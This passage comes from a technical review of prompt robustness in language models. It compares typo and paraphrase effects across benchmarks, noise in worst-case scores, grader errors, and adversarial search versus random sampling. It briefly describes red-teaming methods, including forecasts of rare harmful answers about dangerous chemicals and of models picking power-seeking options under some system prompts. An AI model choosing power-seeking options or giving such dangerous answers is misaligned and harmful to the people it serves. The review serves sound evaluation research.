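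Word-level edits can also change answers with little effect on average accuracy. *perturber* reports that swapping easily confused words had almost no net effect on accuracy, although it changed around fifty answers on each model. Brittlebench attributes up to half of the variation in right and wrong answers to changes in the prompt, but this estimate doesn't separate typos from paraphrases.

### Do the same models suffer from both?

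If typos and paraphrases exposed the same weakness, models that lose more from one would tend to lose more from the other. Spearman's rank correlation tests this by ranking the models on each kind of drop and comparing the two orders. A value of 1 means that the orders are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. For the word-level and paraphrasing columns of the main table,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 52}{8\times 63}\approx 0.38$$

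Here *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, and *n* is the number of models. With only eight models, the correlation would have to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

The result also depends heavily on Llama-3.1-8B, which lost the most from word-level edits and gained from paraphrases. Without it, the correlation is 0.86. The correlation across all eight models is 0.02 when calculated from each group's average drop instead of its worst. We therefore can't tell from these eight models whether those more sensitive to word-level edits also tend to be more sensitive to paraphrases.

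A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. That figure includes swaps between models with nearly equal scores, and Romanou and colleagues don't report how often rerunning the same questions would alter the ranking.

Paraphrases disturbed the ranking of models almost as much as typos did. The rank correlation between the original and altered results averaged 0.82 for typos and between 0.84 and 0.89 for the three types of paraphrase. When prompts included solved examples, typos disturbed the ranking slightly less than paraphrases did, with a correlation of 0.95 compared with 0.92 to 0.93. Typos lower all the models' scores by similar amounts, which leaves much of the ranking intact, while a paraphrase can raise one model's score and lower another's. Paraphrases that barely change the average score could therefore mislead someone choosing between models.

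### Synonyms against sentence structure

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on two kinds of rewording. Llama-3.3-70B produced one version of the test items by replacing words with synonyms, and another by keeping the words but changing the sentence structure, for example from active to passive. The table gives the average drops.

| Benchmark | Score | Synonyms | Sentence structure |
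|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | Accuracy, % | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage) | Overlap with the correct answer, % | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA (open medical questions) | Points out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on familiar words than on grammar. The MMLU result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the synonyms also changed the answer options. One question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more to survival than others. The correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities". The original is the established name of Maslow's theory, and a student who had learned it might not recognise the replacement. Llama-3.3-70B was instructed to preserve specialist terms, but it didn't preserve this one.

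On SQuAD, synonyms did only slightly more harm than structural changes. Llama-3.3-70B had to leave the correct answer in the passage unchanged, but this restriction may not fully explain the small difference, because SQuAD is also a different task.

Llama-3.3-70B's scores allow a rough comparison with Brittlebench. The model lost 9.3 points on MMLU items reworded with synonyms, but only 0.8 points across Brittlebench's six benchmarks when GPT-4o changed the vocabulary. Changes to sentence structure led to much closer losses, of 1.6 points on MMLU and 0.9 on Brittlebench. Brittlebench's paraphrases reword the question, so altered answer options in the MMLU items could account for much of the difference in the synonym results. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the MMLU synonyms itself, so the 9.3-point loss also shows that model-written text isn't always easier for models.

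The larger set of models can also be used to check whether models sensitive to one change tend to be sensitive to the other, although here both changes are rewordings. Across the 23 models, the rank correlation between the two drops in MMLU score is 0.45. It is 0.18 without the three models that scored below 40% on the original questions and so had little room to fall.

As in Brittlebench, a large average drop in scores didn't necessarily change the models' ranking much. Synonyms lowered MMLU scores by 7.7 points but left the ranking almost unchanged. On SQuAD, changes of structure lowered scores less than synonyms did but changed the ranking more. Kostić and colleagues measure agreement between the original and altered rankings with Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical orders. It was 0.98 for synonyms on MMLU and 0.87 for changes of structure on SQuAD.

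### Search queries and summaries

The ranking of typos and paraphrases by harm can reverse when the typos are light and the text is short. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) tested retrievers, the part of a search system that finds the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. They misspelled one keyword per query with a single small edit, such as dropping a letter or swapping two. They produced the paraphrases by automatically translating queries into another language and back, or by using a model trained to paraphrase.

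On MS MARCO, a collection of search queries, paraphrasing lowered every retriever's score by 13% to 20% of its original value. Misspelling a keyword lowered the scores of three general-purpose retrievers built on large language models by only 6% to 12%, but it lowered the score of Contriever, an older and smaller retriever, by about 42%. Paraphrasing therefore did more harm than misspelling to the three newer retrievers, but less to Contriever. Building a retriever on a large language model didn't guarantee protection against misspelling, since two such retrievers trained for queries that need complex reasoning lost about 27%. Replacing a single word with a synonym did more harm than paraphrasing, lowering scores by 22% to 27% across all the retrievers.

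Li and colleagues suggest that query length explains part of this. The MS MARCO queries average six words, so one changed word can remove much of what identifies the right document. On HotpotQA, where queries average 17.6 words, paraphrases lowered scores by only about 3%.

Some of the paraphrases also changed the query's meaning. In one of the paper's examples, "why does king from tekken wear a mask" became "Why the King of Tekken Wears a Mask". King is the name of a character in the Tekken games, and the new version turns his name into a title. A retriever could do worse on the new query even if it handles fluent paraphrases well.

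Paraphrases also did more harm in some of the summarising tests in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, which changed the source articles. The table shows performance drop rates for Mistral-7B on biomedical articles after three kinds of training meant to make models more robust. The paper introduces the last kind.

| Training method | Typos and deletions | Synonyms | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
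| R3F | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| SMART | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| S²R² | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

These scores come from ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary's word sequence matches that of a reference summary. A model given a reworded article may write a correct summary in different words and lose points for it. The paper gives a similar warning about another model's results. The grading test by Deng and colleagues, in which typos did more harm than paraphrases, avoids this problem because it compares marks instead of wording.

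## How much of a worst case is due to counting and noise?

Two studies of fluent rewording found very different effects. Cao and colleagues report a 45-point gap between the best and worst wordings for Llama-2-70b-chat, while the most harmful type of paraphrase in Brittlebench lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by less than half a point. Part of the difference arises because the two studies pick out the worst score at different stages of their calculations. Chance may explain some of the rest. A model can answer the same prompt well once and badly the next time, so the lowest of many scores depends on luck as well as wording.

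### The worst average and the average worst

In the earlier example with two wordings of the spam instruction and two emails, each wording got a different email right. The worst wording's average score was therefore 0.5, but the average of each email's worst score was 0. Brittlebench reports the first kind of figure and RobustAlpacaEval reports the second. If one of the two wordings were the original, Brittlebench would report no drop, while RobustAlpacaEval would report the largest possible gap.

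The 45-point gap is also measured from the best wording to the worst. Llama-2-70b-chat's score falls 23 points when measured from the original wording, as in Brittlebench.

The studies roughly agree that paraphrasing does little harm to average scores. Across RobustAlpacaEval's seven models, the ten paraphrases scored about 2 points below the original requests on average.

RobustAlpacaEval can't be matched exactly to Brittlebench, because no single type of paraphrase is applied to all its requests, so it has no equivalent of Brittlebench's worst average. The studies also differ in models, tasks and baselines. Claude's baseline was 79% on multiple-choice questions, while Llama's was a 32% chance of beating GPT-4 Turbo on open-ended requests.

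### What chance does to a minimum

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering any request correctly, whatever the wording. If it answers eleven wordings of a request, the chance that all eleven answers are right is

$$0.8^{11} \approx 0.086$$

Its average worst score is therefore about 9%, and its average best score is almost 100%. A tester would measure a 91-point gap even though the wording makes no difference.

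That calculation assumes luck affects every request equally. The table compares it with two other models that also average 80% and ignore wording.

| How the model reaches 80% | Average worst of 11 | Average best of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| An 80% chance on every request | 9% | 100% |
| Always right on 60% of requests, a coin toss on the others | 60% | 100% |
| Always right on 80% of requests, always wrong on the others | 80% | 80% |

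A tester can't tell from the average score which kind of model they have. They can find out by running one unchanged prompt for each request as many times as there are variants, grading every answer afresh, and taking the lowest score. This is the noise floor for the worst case, and only a worst case below it is evidence that the wordings lowered the score. The counts have to match because the minimum tends to fall as scores are added.

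*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) controls for noise by running one prompt with ten random seeds and comparing the spread of results with the spread across 30 wordings. The unequal numbers matter less than they would for a worst case, because standard deviations don't keep growing with the number of runs.

Rerunning the same prompt can change the result more than switching to a different prompt. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, gave 12 models ten prompts asking for uses of a plastic bottle, and ran each prompt 100 times per model. Differences between runs of the same prompt accounted for 34% of the variance in the number of ideas, and differences between prompts for only 4%. For the originality of the ideas, reruns accounted for 11% and prompts for 36%. Creative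 tasks invite varied answers, so the rerun shares probably overstate the noise in a multiple-choice test.

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word, and many studies set it to zero to reduce the noise. Haase and colleagues point out that answers can still vary because of how the hardware groups and orders its calculations. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy at temperature zero varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

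A temperature of zero can also hide uncertainty. If a model rates "spam" and "not spam" as almost equally likely, it will usually give the same answer on every rerun, but a trivial change of wording may change the answer. The rerun control would then attribute the change to the wording. The user does get a different answer, but the underlying cause is that the model was close to undecided, and almost any other rewording might have changed the answer too.

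### How much of RobustAlpacaEval's gap is noise?

Cao and colleagues do not report rerunning any prompt unchanged. They answered "No" to the question about error bars on the conference's checklist, explaining that they focused on a new benchmark and a preliminary assessment.

They do show how Llama-2-70b-chat's average worst score falls as the number of wordings grows. A model of pure chance can reproduce that fall. If every score comes at random from one suitably shaped distribution (a Weibull distribution), regardless of the request or its wording, the expected lowest of *k* scores is the average score divided by a power of *k*. A power of 0.47 fits well:

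$$\text{expected worst of } k = 29.18 \times k^{-0.47}$$

| Number of wordings | Published average worst | Pure chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| 2 | 21.0 | 21.1 |
| 4 | 15.4 | 15.2 |
| 8 | 11.2 | 11.0 |
| 11 | 9.4 | 9.5 |

Real differences between wordings would produce the same curve as noise with the same spread, so the good fit doesn't prove that the gap is noise. But the curve does cast doubt on the paper's claim that the scores converge quickly. Going from ten wordings to eleven still lowered the worst score by 0.55 points, and the formula sets no lower limit above zero.

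Comparing models gives better evidence. If a wording is bad in itself, several models should do poorly on it, whereas chance should affect each model separately. Cao and colleagues used Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how far models agreed in ranking the eleven wordings. They classed a W above 0.5 as strong agreement. But when *m* models rank the wordings at random, the expected value of W is 1/*m*, not 0, which makes a large difference when there are few models.

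| Models compared | Number of models | Kendall's W | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 2 | 0.548 | 0.500 |
| Llama-2 | 3 | 0.443 | 0.333 |
| Llama, Gemma and Mistral at 7B | 3 | 0.401 | 0.333 |
| All | 7 | 0.238 | 0.143 |

The "strong" agreement between the Gemma models is barely above chance. For all seven models, a W of 0.238 corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.11 between pairs of models. Still, agreement in every group is above its chance level, and the excess for the seven models, averaged over the whole benchmark, is too large to be luck. So some wordings do seem worse for several models at once, although paraphrases that slightly changed the task could cause the same pattern.

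A wording could reliably mislead Llama but not Gemma, and W would not detect it, so the low agreement doesn't mean that everything else is noise. Only reruns could show how much of the 45 points is due to wording.

### Brittlebench's split of the variance

Romanou and colleagues try to separate hard questions from harmful changes of wording. They record whether a model answered each question correctly under each change, and split the variance of these right-or-wrong results in two:

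$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y\mid D]\big)}_{\text{item part}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y\mid D)\big]}_{\text{prompt part}}$$

*Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *D* is the question, and *P* is the change to the prompt. The item part is large when some questions are consistently easy and others consistently hard, and the prompt part is large when the model gets the same question right under some changes and wrong under others. If the model gets a question right in a share *p* of the versions, that question contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the prompt part, which is zero if the result never changes and 0.25 if half the answers are right.

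In the example with two emails, each email has an average of 0.5, so the item part is zero and the prompt part is the whole variance, even though the average over both emails is the same for every prompt. The same can happen across a whole benchmark. Suppose a model averages 80% over all versions of a benchmark, so the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If a quarter of that, 0.04, is the prompt part, the model must have given both right and wrong answers to at least 16% of the questions, because the prompt part is the average of the variance within each question, which is at most 0.25, and 0.04 / 0.25 = 0.16.

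The prompt part was about half of the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. But each model answered each version only once, so a change due to chance can't be distinguished from a change due to wording. Romanou and colleagues therefore describe the prompt part as an upper bound. Their full derivation has a third term for differences between reruns, which they assume is close to zero because the models ran almost deterministically.

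Brittlebench's formula resembles one in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), which also splits variance into a part between questions and a part within them. That paper gets the within-question part by sampling several answers to the same question, which measures noise directly. Brittlebench uses changed prompts instead of repeated answers.

Guessing can also inflate the prompt part. A model that guessed at random among four options would have no item part, so it would look completely brittle. This might matter for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions and one of two benchmarks where the prompt part exceeded half. Romanou and colleagues suggest instead that models have become similarly competent on these benchmarks, so they now differ mainly in robustness.

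On MMLU, the other benchmark, Messing found that accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, and that wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance. But that percentage describes uncertainty in the overall score, where changes in opposite directions cancel out, while Brittlebench counts changes in individual answers. The four wordings also contained none of Brittlebench's typos or stray spaces.

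### When the grader misses the answer

Besides random noise, a grader can make the same mistake every time. If it looks for "B" and the model writes "Option 2", it will mark a correct answer wrong on every run. Reruns won't reveal the problem, because the error depends on the format of the prompt. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a study of unstable reasoning, reports that fixing the prompt or the answer-extraction program corrected systematic errors but left the variation between runs.

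Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that such errors explain much of the reported sensitivity to wording. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each. On three multiple-choice benchmarks, the conventional method counts the option to which the model gives the highest probability as its choice, without using a written answer. They compared this with a model judge that decides whether the written answer matches the correct one.

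On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under the conventional method. With four options, guessing would give 25%, so the method was probably not detecting the model's choice on the worst template. Under the judge, the range shrank to 17 percentage points.

Even that figure may be too high. The paper reports a standard deviation of half a point for the same scores, but 12 scores with a range of 17 points must have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points. The range may be a misprint for 1.7 points.

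The rankings of four open models also became more consistent across templates. The average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA. A strict program can do as well as a judge if its rules are good. On the mathematics benchmark, where the program recognised equivalent expressions, the correlation was already 0.96 without a judge.

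The result doesn't explain the gap in RobustAlpacaEval, which already used a model judge. It also concerns averages over whole benchmarks, which can stay the same while individual answers change. Hua and colleagues had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the verdict was the same every time, which they take as evidence that templates matter little. But for the other 27%, at least one template changed the verdict, and on GPQA the share was 48%. An average worst score would reflect all of those changes.

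A model used as a judge can also add variation. On ARC-Challenge, Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 points when Gemini judged the answers and 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini did. In Messing's analysis of safety grading, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance, while the wording of the grading prompt on its own accounted for less than 0.5%.

Other evidence suggests that some sensitivity remains without sampling noise or a judge. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 small models and read the probabilities of the five possible answers directly. On average, switching between equivalent prompts moved the answers by about half a step to a full step on the five-point scale. Changes to the task instruction or the option labels usually had more effect than paraphrases of the questions. Schwager and colleagues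 acknowledge that the probabilities may not match what the model would write, a weakness shared by the method that Hua and colleagues criticise.

### Do typos and paraphrases suffer equally?

Paraphrases look worse than typos in the best-known studies because of how the drops are counted. RobustAlpacaEval's 71% drop rate for Llama-2-70b-chat uses the worst score for each query, averaged over all queries, while PromptRobust's 17% to 21% for typos uses scores for whole datasets. Brittlebench counts both the same way and finds that typos do more harm.

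Noise affects a minimum much more than an average, because lucky and unlucky answers largely cancel out in an average. Brittlebench's average drop of 7.9 points for typos is therefore unlikely to be mostly noise. Its drops of 0.0 to 0.6 points for paraphrases are so small that rerunning the original questions might produce them.

Noise can hide a real difference between paraphrases and deliberate perturbations in a worst-of-*k* score. Suppose paraphrases leave a model's chance of a right answer at 80% on every request, and typos lower it to 72%. With eleven variants of each kind, the average worst-case score would be 9% for paraphrases and 3% for typos, so both would look very harmful even though the paraphrases had no effect.

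Grading errors could bias the comparison between paraphrases and perturbations in either direction. Claude's losses from typos and similar edits were smaller when Romanou and colleagues left out unreadable answers, but they don't report the same figure for paraphrases. Hua and colleagues didn't test typos. Haase and colleagues tested one reworded and one misspelled prompt, running each 100 times per model, but their variance shares combine these with prompts that assign a persona or ask for step-by-step reasoning.

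## What does a search find that sampling misses?

RobustAlpacaEval stops at eleven wordings of each request because Cao and colleagues judged that Llama-2-70b-chat's average worst score was levelling off by then. The score does fall by fewer points as wordings are added, but a score approaching zero has fewer points left to lose. The share of the score that remains after each doubling of the number of wordings is more informative. The last column below shows this share, which is calculated from the published scores and does not appear in the paper.

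| Number of wordings | Average worst score | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 29.18 → 21.01 | 0.72 |
| 2 → 4 | 21.01 → 15.40 | 0.73 |
| 4 → 8 | 15.40 → 11.19 | 0.73 |
| 5 → 10 | 13.95 → 9.93 | 0.71 |

The last column stays at about 0.72. It would climb towards 1 if the score were nearing a floor, so there is no sign of a floor yet.

The data can't support extending the curve to a worst score of about 3 with 100 wordings and about 1 with 1,000. Every point on the curve is an average over subsets of the same eleven wordings, so the curve contains no information about a twelfth. Some requests may be so easy that no fluent wording spoils them, and the curve would then flatten somewhere beyond eleven.

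### What eleven wordings can miss

Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of the wordings that people might use for a request, and a tester draws *k* of them independently. The chance that the tester sees no failure at all is

$$(1-p)^k$$

| Share of wordings that fail | Chance that 11 draws miss them all | Draws needed for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 29 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
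| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

If a model succeeds on every sampled wording of a request, that proves little about how it handles the other wordings. Even if it fails on 24% of all wordings, a random sample of eleven will contain no failures about 5% of the time.

Testing a whole benchmark is more informative than testing a single request. If a model fails on 1% of the wordings of each of 100 requests, trying eleven wordings per request will expose a failure on about 10 requests. The tester learns that the weakness exists, but not that the other 90 or so requests have it too.

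The formula assumes that the draws are independent and come from the wordings users would choose. RobustAlpacaEval's paraphrases meet neither condition exactly, because GPT-4 wrote them and was told to vary them. If GPT-4 would never write a certain phrase, requesting more paraphrases won't add it to the sample.

### What feedback adds

An instruction with ten replaceable words and five synonyms for each has 6<sup>10</sup> possible versions, or about 60 million, because each original word can also stay. A search like TextFooler's, which ranks the words and then swaps them one at a time, needs about 60 trials, ten to rank the words and fifty to test the synonyms. If each swap does the same amount of harm whatever the other words are, choosing the most harmful option at each position produces the worst version. Sixty random draws would have about a one-in-a-million chance of including it.

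The search is this efficient only because each result helps determine which version to try next. If the model fails only when two particular synonyms appear together, testing either one alone doesn't reveal the problem, so a search that changes one word at a time has no basis for choosing that pair over any other. Real instructions probably lie somewhere between these two cases.

A search also provides narrower information than sampling does. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) defines a classifier's average-case robustness as the probability that it keeps its answer when random noise is added to the input. Sampling estimates that probability, while an adversarial test checks only whether it is below 1. A classifier that fails on half the noisy inputs therefore gets the same result as one that fails on a single input in a billion.

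Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search can find a failure too rare to occur in practice. It can also miss common failures, either because it alters the wrong part of the input or because it stops at a case that is only fairly bad. A failed search therefore doesn't show that the allowed set is safe, only that this procedure found nothing with this budget.

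### Searching only fluent paraphrases

Most searches over text produce the visible typos and odd synonyms of TextFooler and its relatives. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, searched among paraphrases instead. Their program translated a sentence into other languages and back, which yields many rewordings with a probability for each. It scored a rewording *x′* of the sentence *x* by

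$$S(x,x')=\min\left(1,\frac{P(x'\mid x)}{P(x\mid x)}\right)$$

A sentence with many good paraphrases spreads its probability thinly among them. Dividing each paraphrase's probability by the probability of getting the original back corrects for that. The researchers used human judgements to set the lowest score that counted as keeping the meaning.

The search program uses the model's answers to determine when to stop, but not to choose which paraphrase to try next. People in the same study used feedback more fully. Each had ten attempts to reword an input so that the model would get it wrong, and saw after each attempt whether the answer had changed. Other people then judged whether the successful rewordings kept the meaning.

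The table shows results for 300 comparisons on each of two tasks: answering multiple-choice questions about pictures and classifying film reviews. The models had answered all of the original inputs correctly.

| Who found a rewording that kept the meaning and caused an error? | Picture questions (%) | Film reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person | 16 | 15 |
| Only the program | 18 | 16 |
| Both | 18 | 10 |
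| Neither | 48 | 59 |

The two did about equally well overall, but often on different inputs. Of the inputs where at least one found a failure, the program missed 30% of the picture questions and 37% of the reviews. Some inputs in the bottom row presumably also have harmful paraphrases.

One reason for the difference is that people made larger changes. Their rewordings of the reviews differed from the originals by 43 characters on average, compared with 9 for the program's. The program's own meaning check also caused it to miss some cases. When Ribeiro and colleagues had people choose the best of the program's top five candidates, the success rate rose from 36% to 45% on the picture questions and from 26% to 33% on the reviews.

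Neither result shows how well random paraphrases would have done, because no third group tried them. The number of attempts also differed. The people had ten each, while the program could continue until it ran out of sufficiently similar paraphrases. The models were small and based on 2016 designs, so these rates can't be used to estimate how current language models would perform.

The study's second step measured how often harmful rewordings cause errors, which a search normally doesn't do. A program turned the rewordings into general replacement rules and applied each rule to a whole set of test questions. Replacing "color" with "colour" turned 2.2% of the correct answers about pictures into wrong ones, and replacing "What" with "Which" before a noun turned 3.9% wrong. These figures leave out wrong answers that became right, so they don't measure the drop in accuracy. A tester can therefore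 search for a suspicious wording first and then measure how often it causes errors.

The "colour" rule also gives a wording that a sampler might never draw. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the model's training data was mostly American. A paraphrasing program trained on similar text would seldom write "colour", but British users write it all the time.

### The same number of tries

A fair comparison would give the search and the sampler the same set of allowed prompts and the same number of model runs. The worst prompt from each would then need grading on new inputs, to remove the part of its low score that came from luck. PromptRobust's programs used about 100 passes through a dataset to find each altered prompt, so a matching sampler would try 100 random edits of the same prompt and keep the worst. PromptRobust and CatAttack don't include a matching sampler, and RobustAlpacaEval has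 no search to compare with its sample.

Comparing methods at the same number of tries can mislead when some tries cost more than others. Jones and colleagues considered a tester choosing between many queries written by a cheaper model and fewer written by a better one. In one of their cases, the better model's queries were more dangerous when both models wrote the same number, but the cheaper model produced a more dangerous worst query when it wrote ten times as many.

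The clearest comparison with equal budgets comes from image classifiers. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, wanted a scale that runs from average to worst-case performance. They measured the loss, which grows as the answers get worse, over random changes δ to an image, and combined the results as

$$\left(\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\left[\text{loss}(\delta)^q\right]\right)^{1/q}$$

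When *q* is 1, the formula gives the average loss. As *q* grows, the largest losses count for more, and the result approaches the largest loss. Suppose 99 of 100 equally common wordings of an instruction have a loss of 0.1 and the last has a loss of 1. The result is 0.11 for *q* = 1, 0.63 for *q* = 10 and 0.95 for *q* = 100.

Rice and colleagues estimated these values using random samples and a guided method that focuses more on harmful changes. For *q* = 1, the two estimates agreed. For *q* = 100, the guided estimate was far higher after the same number of steps, because the random samples rarely included the changes that most affect the result.

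Their figures also allow a direct comparison between sampled and searched worst cases. With 500 random samples and *q* = 1,000, the formula always gives a value within 1% of the largest loss in the sample, so the third column below effectively shows the worst of 500 random samples. The classifiers sorted small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection.

| Training, and the changes allowed | Average loss | Worst of 500 random changes | Searched worst |
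|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, slight changes to every pixel | 0.5 | 1.2 | 18.1 |
| Training on searched changes, slight changes to every pixel | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Ordinary training, flips, small rotations, scaling and cropping | 0.5 | 3.9 | 5.6 |

In the first row, the search took 50 steps from each of ten starting points, so it had as many tries as the 500 random samples. It found a loss 15 times as high as random sampling did, though each step took somewhat more computation than a random sample because the search also had to calculate which way to move. In the last row, random sampling got most of the way to the search's result with roughly a twentieth as many tries.

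The size of the set of allowed changes probably explains much of this contrast. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers, and pixel noise can change each one separately. Flips, rotations, scaling and cropping involve only a few choices, and 500 random draws cover those well.

The same reasoning should apply to prompts. An 85-character instruction has at most 84 versions with one pair of neighbouring letters swapped, so a tester can try them all without a search. If the rules allow ten synonym swaps, or any fluent paraphrase, a sample covers almost none of the possible versions, and a search could improve on it by much more. The size of that improvement is uncertain because the pixel search in the first row could use the model's internals to calculate the most harmful direction, while a black-box search over words can use only the model's answers.

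The middle row shows that training on searched changes lowered the worst loss found by search from 18.1 to 1.4 but raised the average loss from 0.5 to 0.7. A tester who looked only at random changes would therefore prefer the ordinary classifier, while one who looked only at the search would strongly prefer the classifier trained on searched changes.

Rice and colleagues argue that people usually want something between those extremes. A worst-case test can give too much weight to changes that almost never occur, while an average can hide a small but real group of very harmful ones. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) objects that *q* is hard to choose or interpret, since no clear rule connects its value to how robust a trained model will be. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the objection.

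For prompts, worst-of-*k* is a simpler intermediate measure. It equals the average when *k* is 1 and moves towards the worst case as *k* grows. Unlike *q*, *k* has a plain meaning, which is the number of wordings someone tries.

### Does a random failure imply a nearby one?

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) proposes a closer connection between sampled and searched failures. It claims that image classifiers' errors on random noise and on deliberately altered images are two signs of the same phenomenon. It recommends that people who build defences against deliberate changes also test them on random corruption.

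The simplest case shows why the two could be linked. Imagine every possible image as a point in space, with a flat boundary between the images that the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. A tester adds bell-curve noise of size σ to every number in an image, and the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong. The distance from the original image to the nearest error is then

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

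where Φ<sup>−1</sup>(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share μ of the curve below it. If μ is 1%, the nearest error is 2.3σ away. But noise in 3,072 numbers moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 55σ in total, mostly in directions that make no difference to the answer. A search that heads straight for the boundary reaches an error with a change about 24 times smaller.

Reducing the random failure rate barely helps. With one error in 10 million noisy copies, the nearest error is still only 5.2σ away, about twice as far as before. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar result on an artificial dataset, where a search found nearby errors even though fewer than one random sample in 10 million produced one.

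Little of this geometry carries over to text. Pixels can change by tiny amounts, but an instruction can't change gradually from "mentions" to "explains". A model turns words into lists of numbers internally, but most points between two words' lists correspond to no text that a user could type. Typos and synonyms don't follow a bell curve, and nobody has shown that the boundary between good and bad prompts is close to flat.

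If random typos sometimes make a model fail, then the allowed set contains harmful typos that a search could find. The search may find one easily even if random typos rarely cause failures. But this reasoning applies only to random and searched versions of the same kind of change, so it gives no reason to expect that a model that often fails on typos will also fail on fluent paraphrases.

### Forecasting rare failures from a sample

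A tester who can't run thousands of draws might still be able to estimate what they would have shown. Jones and colleagues developed a way to do this for language models. They look at how likely each query is to cause a given bad behaviour, instead of recording whether it did so once. A query that looks harmless when run once may still cause the behaviour in one run out of 200.

The method has three steps:

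1. Estimate that probability for each query in a sample of, say, 1,000, either by running the query many times or from the probabilities that the model gives to particular words.
2. Take the ten highest values and fit a line to how they rise with rarity.
3. Extend the line to the most dangerous query expected among 10,000 or 100,000.

If *Q*(*n*) is the probability that only one query in *n* reaches, the line amounts to

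$$-\ln Q(n)=A\,n^{-c}$$

with *A* and *c* fitted to the sample. Here is an invented example for the spam instruction. One wording in 100 gives at least a 1% chance of a certain mistake, and one in 1,000 gives at least a 5% chance. The formula then predicts a 14% chance for the worst wording in 10,000 and 28% for the worst in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on queries asking for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they predicted the highest probability of one specific harmful answer among up to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was about a factor of 50, so some must have missed badly. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of about a factor of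 250 and underestimated the risk more than twice as often.

Another test used prompts closer to ordinary instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that set up an assistant for a job such as sales or medical advice. The researchers measured how likely each prompt made the model to choose a power-seeking or otherwise unwanted option in multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 on questions where no prompt in the sample had pushed the probability above one half, which is when a tester most needs a forecast.

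Those system prompts describe different jobs, so they aren't paraphrases of one another. Applying the method to paraphrases would require hundreds of wordings of one request and several graded answers to each. The published RobustAlpacaEval scores aren't enough, since they cover eleven wordings per request with no reruns.

The forecasts also assume that later queries come from the same source as the sample and that users don't adapt their queries to the model's answers. An attacker does adapt, so a forecast from a sample can't replace a search when someone is trying to cause the failure. Ordinary users can also break the assumption, for example by using British spellings when the tester sampled only American wordings. The ten worst wordings in that sample may all fail because they are ambiguous. The fitted line would then predict how often ambiguity causes failures among many more American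 wordings, but not how often a spelling like "colour" does.

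## Do the two failures share a cause?

Typos and fluent paraphrases can both turn a right answer into a wrong one, but they may do so for different reasons. If they share a cause, questions that a model gets wrong after a typo should also tend to go wrong after a paraphrase. Similar changes should also appear inside the model before both kinds of failure, and training a model to withstand typos should help it with paraphrases it wasn't trained on. Comparing models can't replace these tests, because the correlation across Brittlebench's eight models was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

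### Do the same questions fail?

Brittlebench (Romanou and colleagues) tested models on the same questions with typos and with paraphrases, so its raw results could show whether both changes cause failures on the same questions. But the paper reports average scores for each change, which don't show that overlap.

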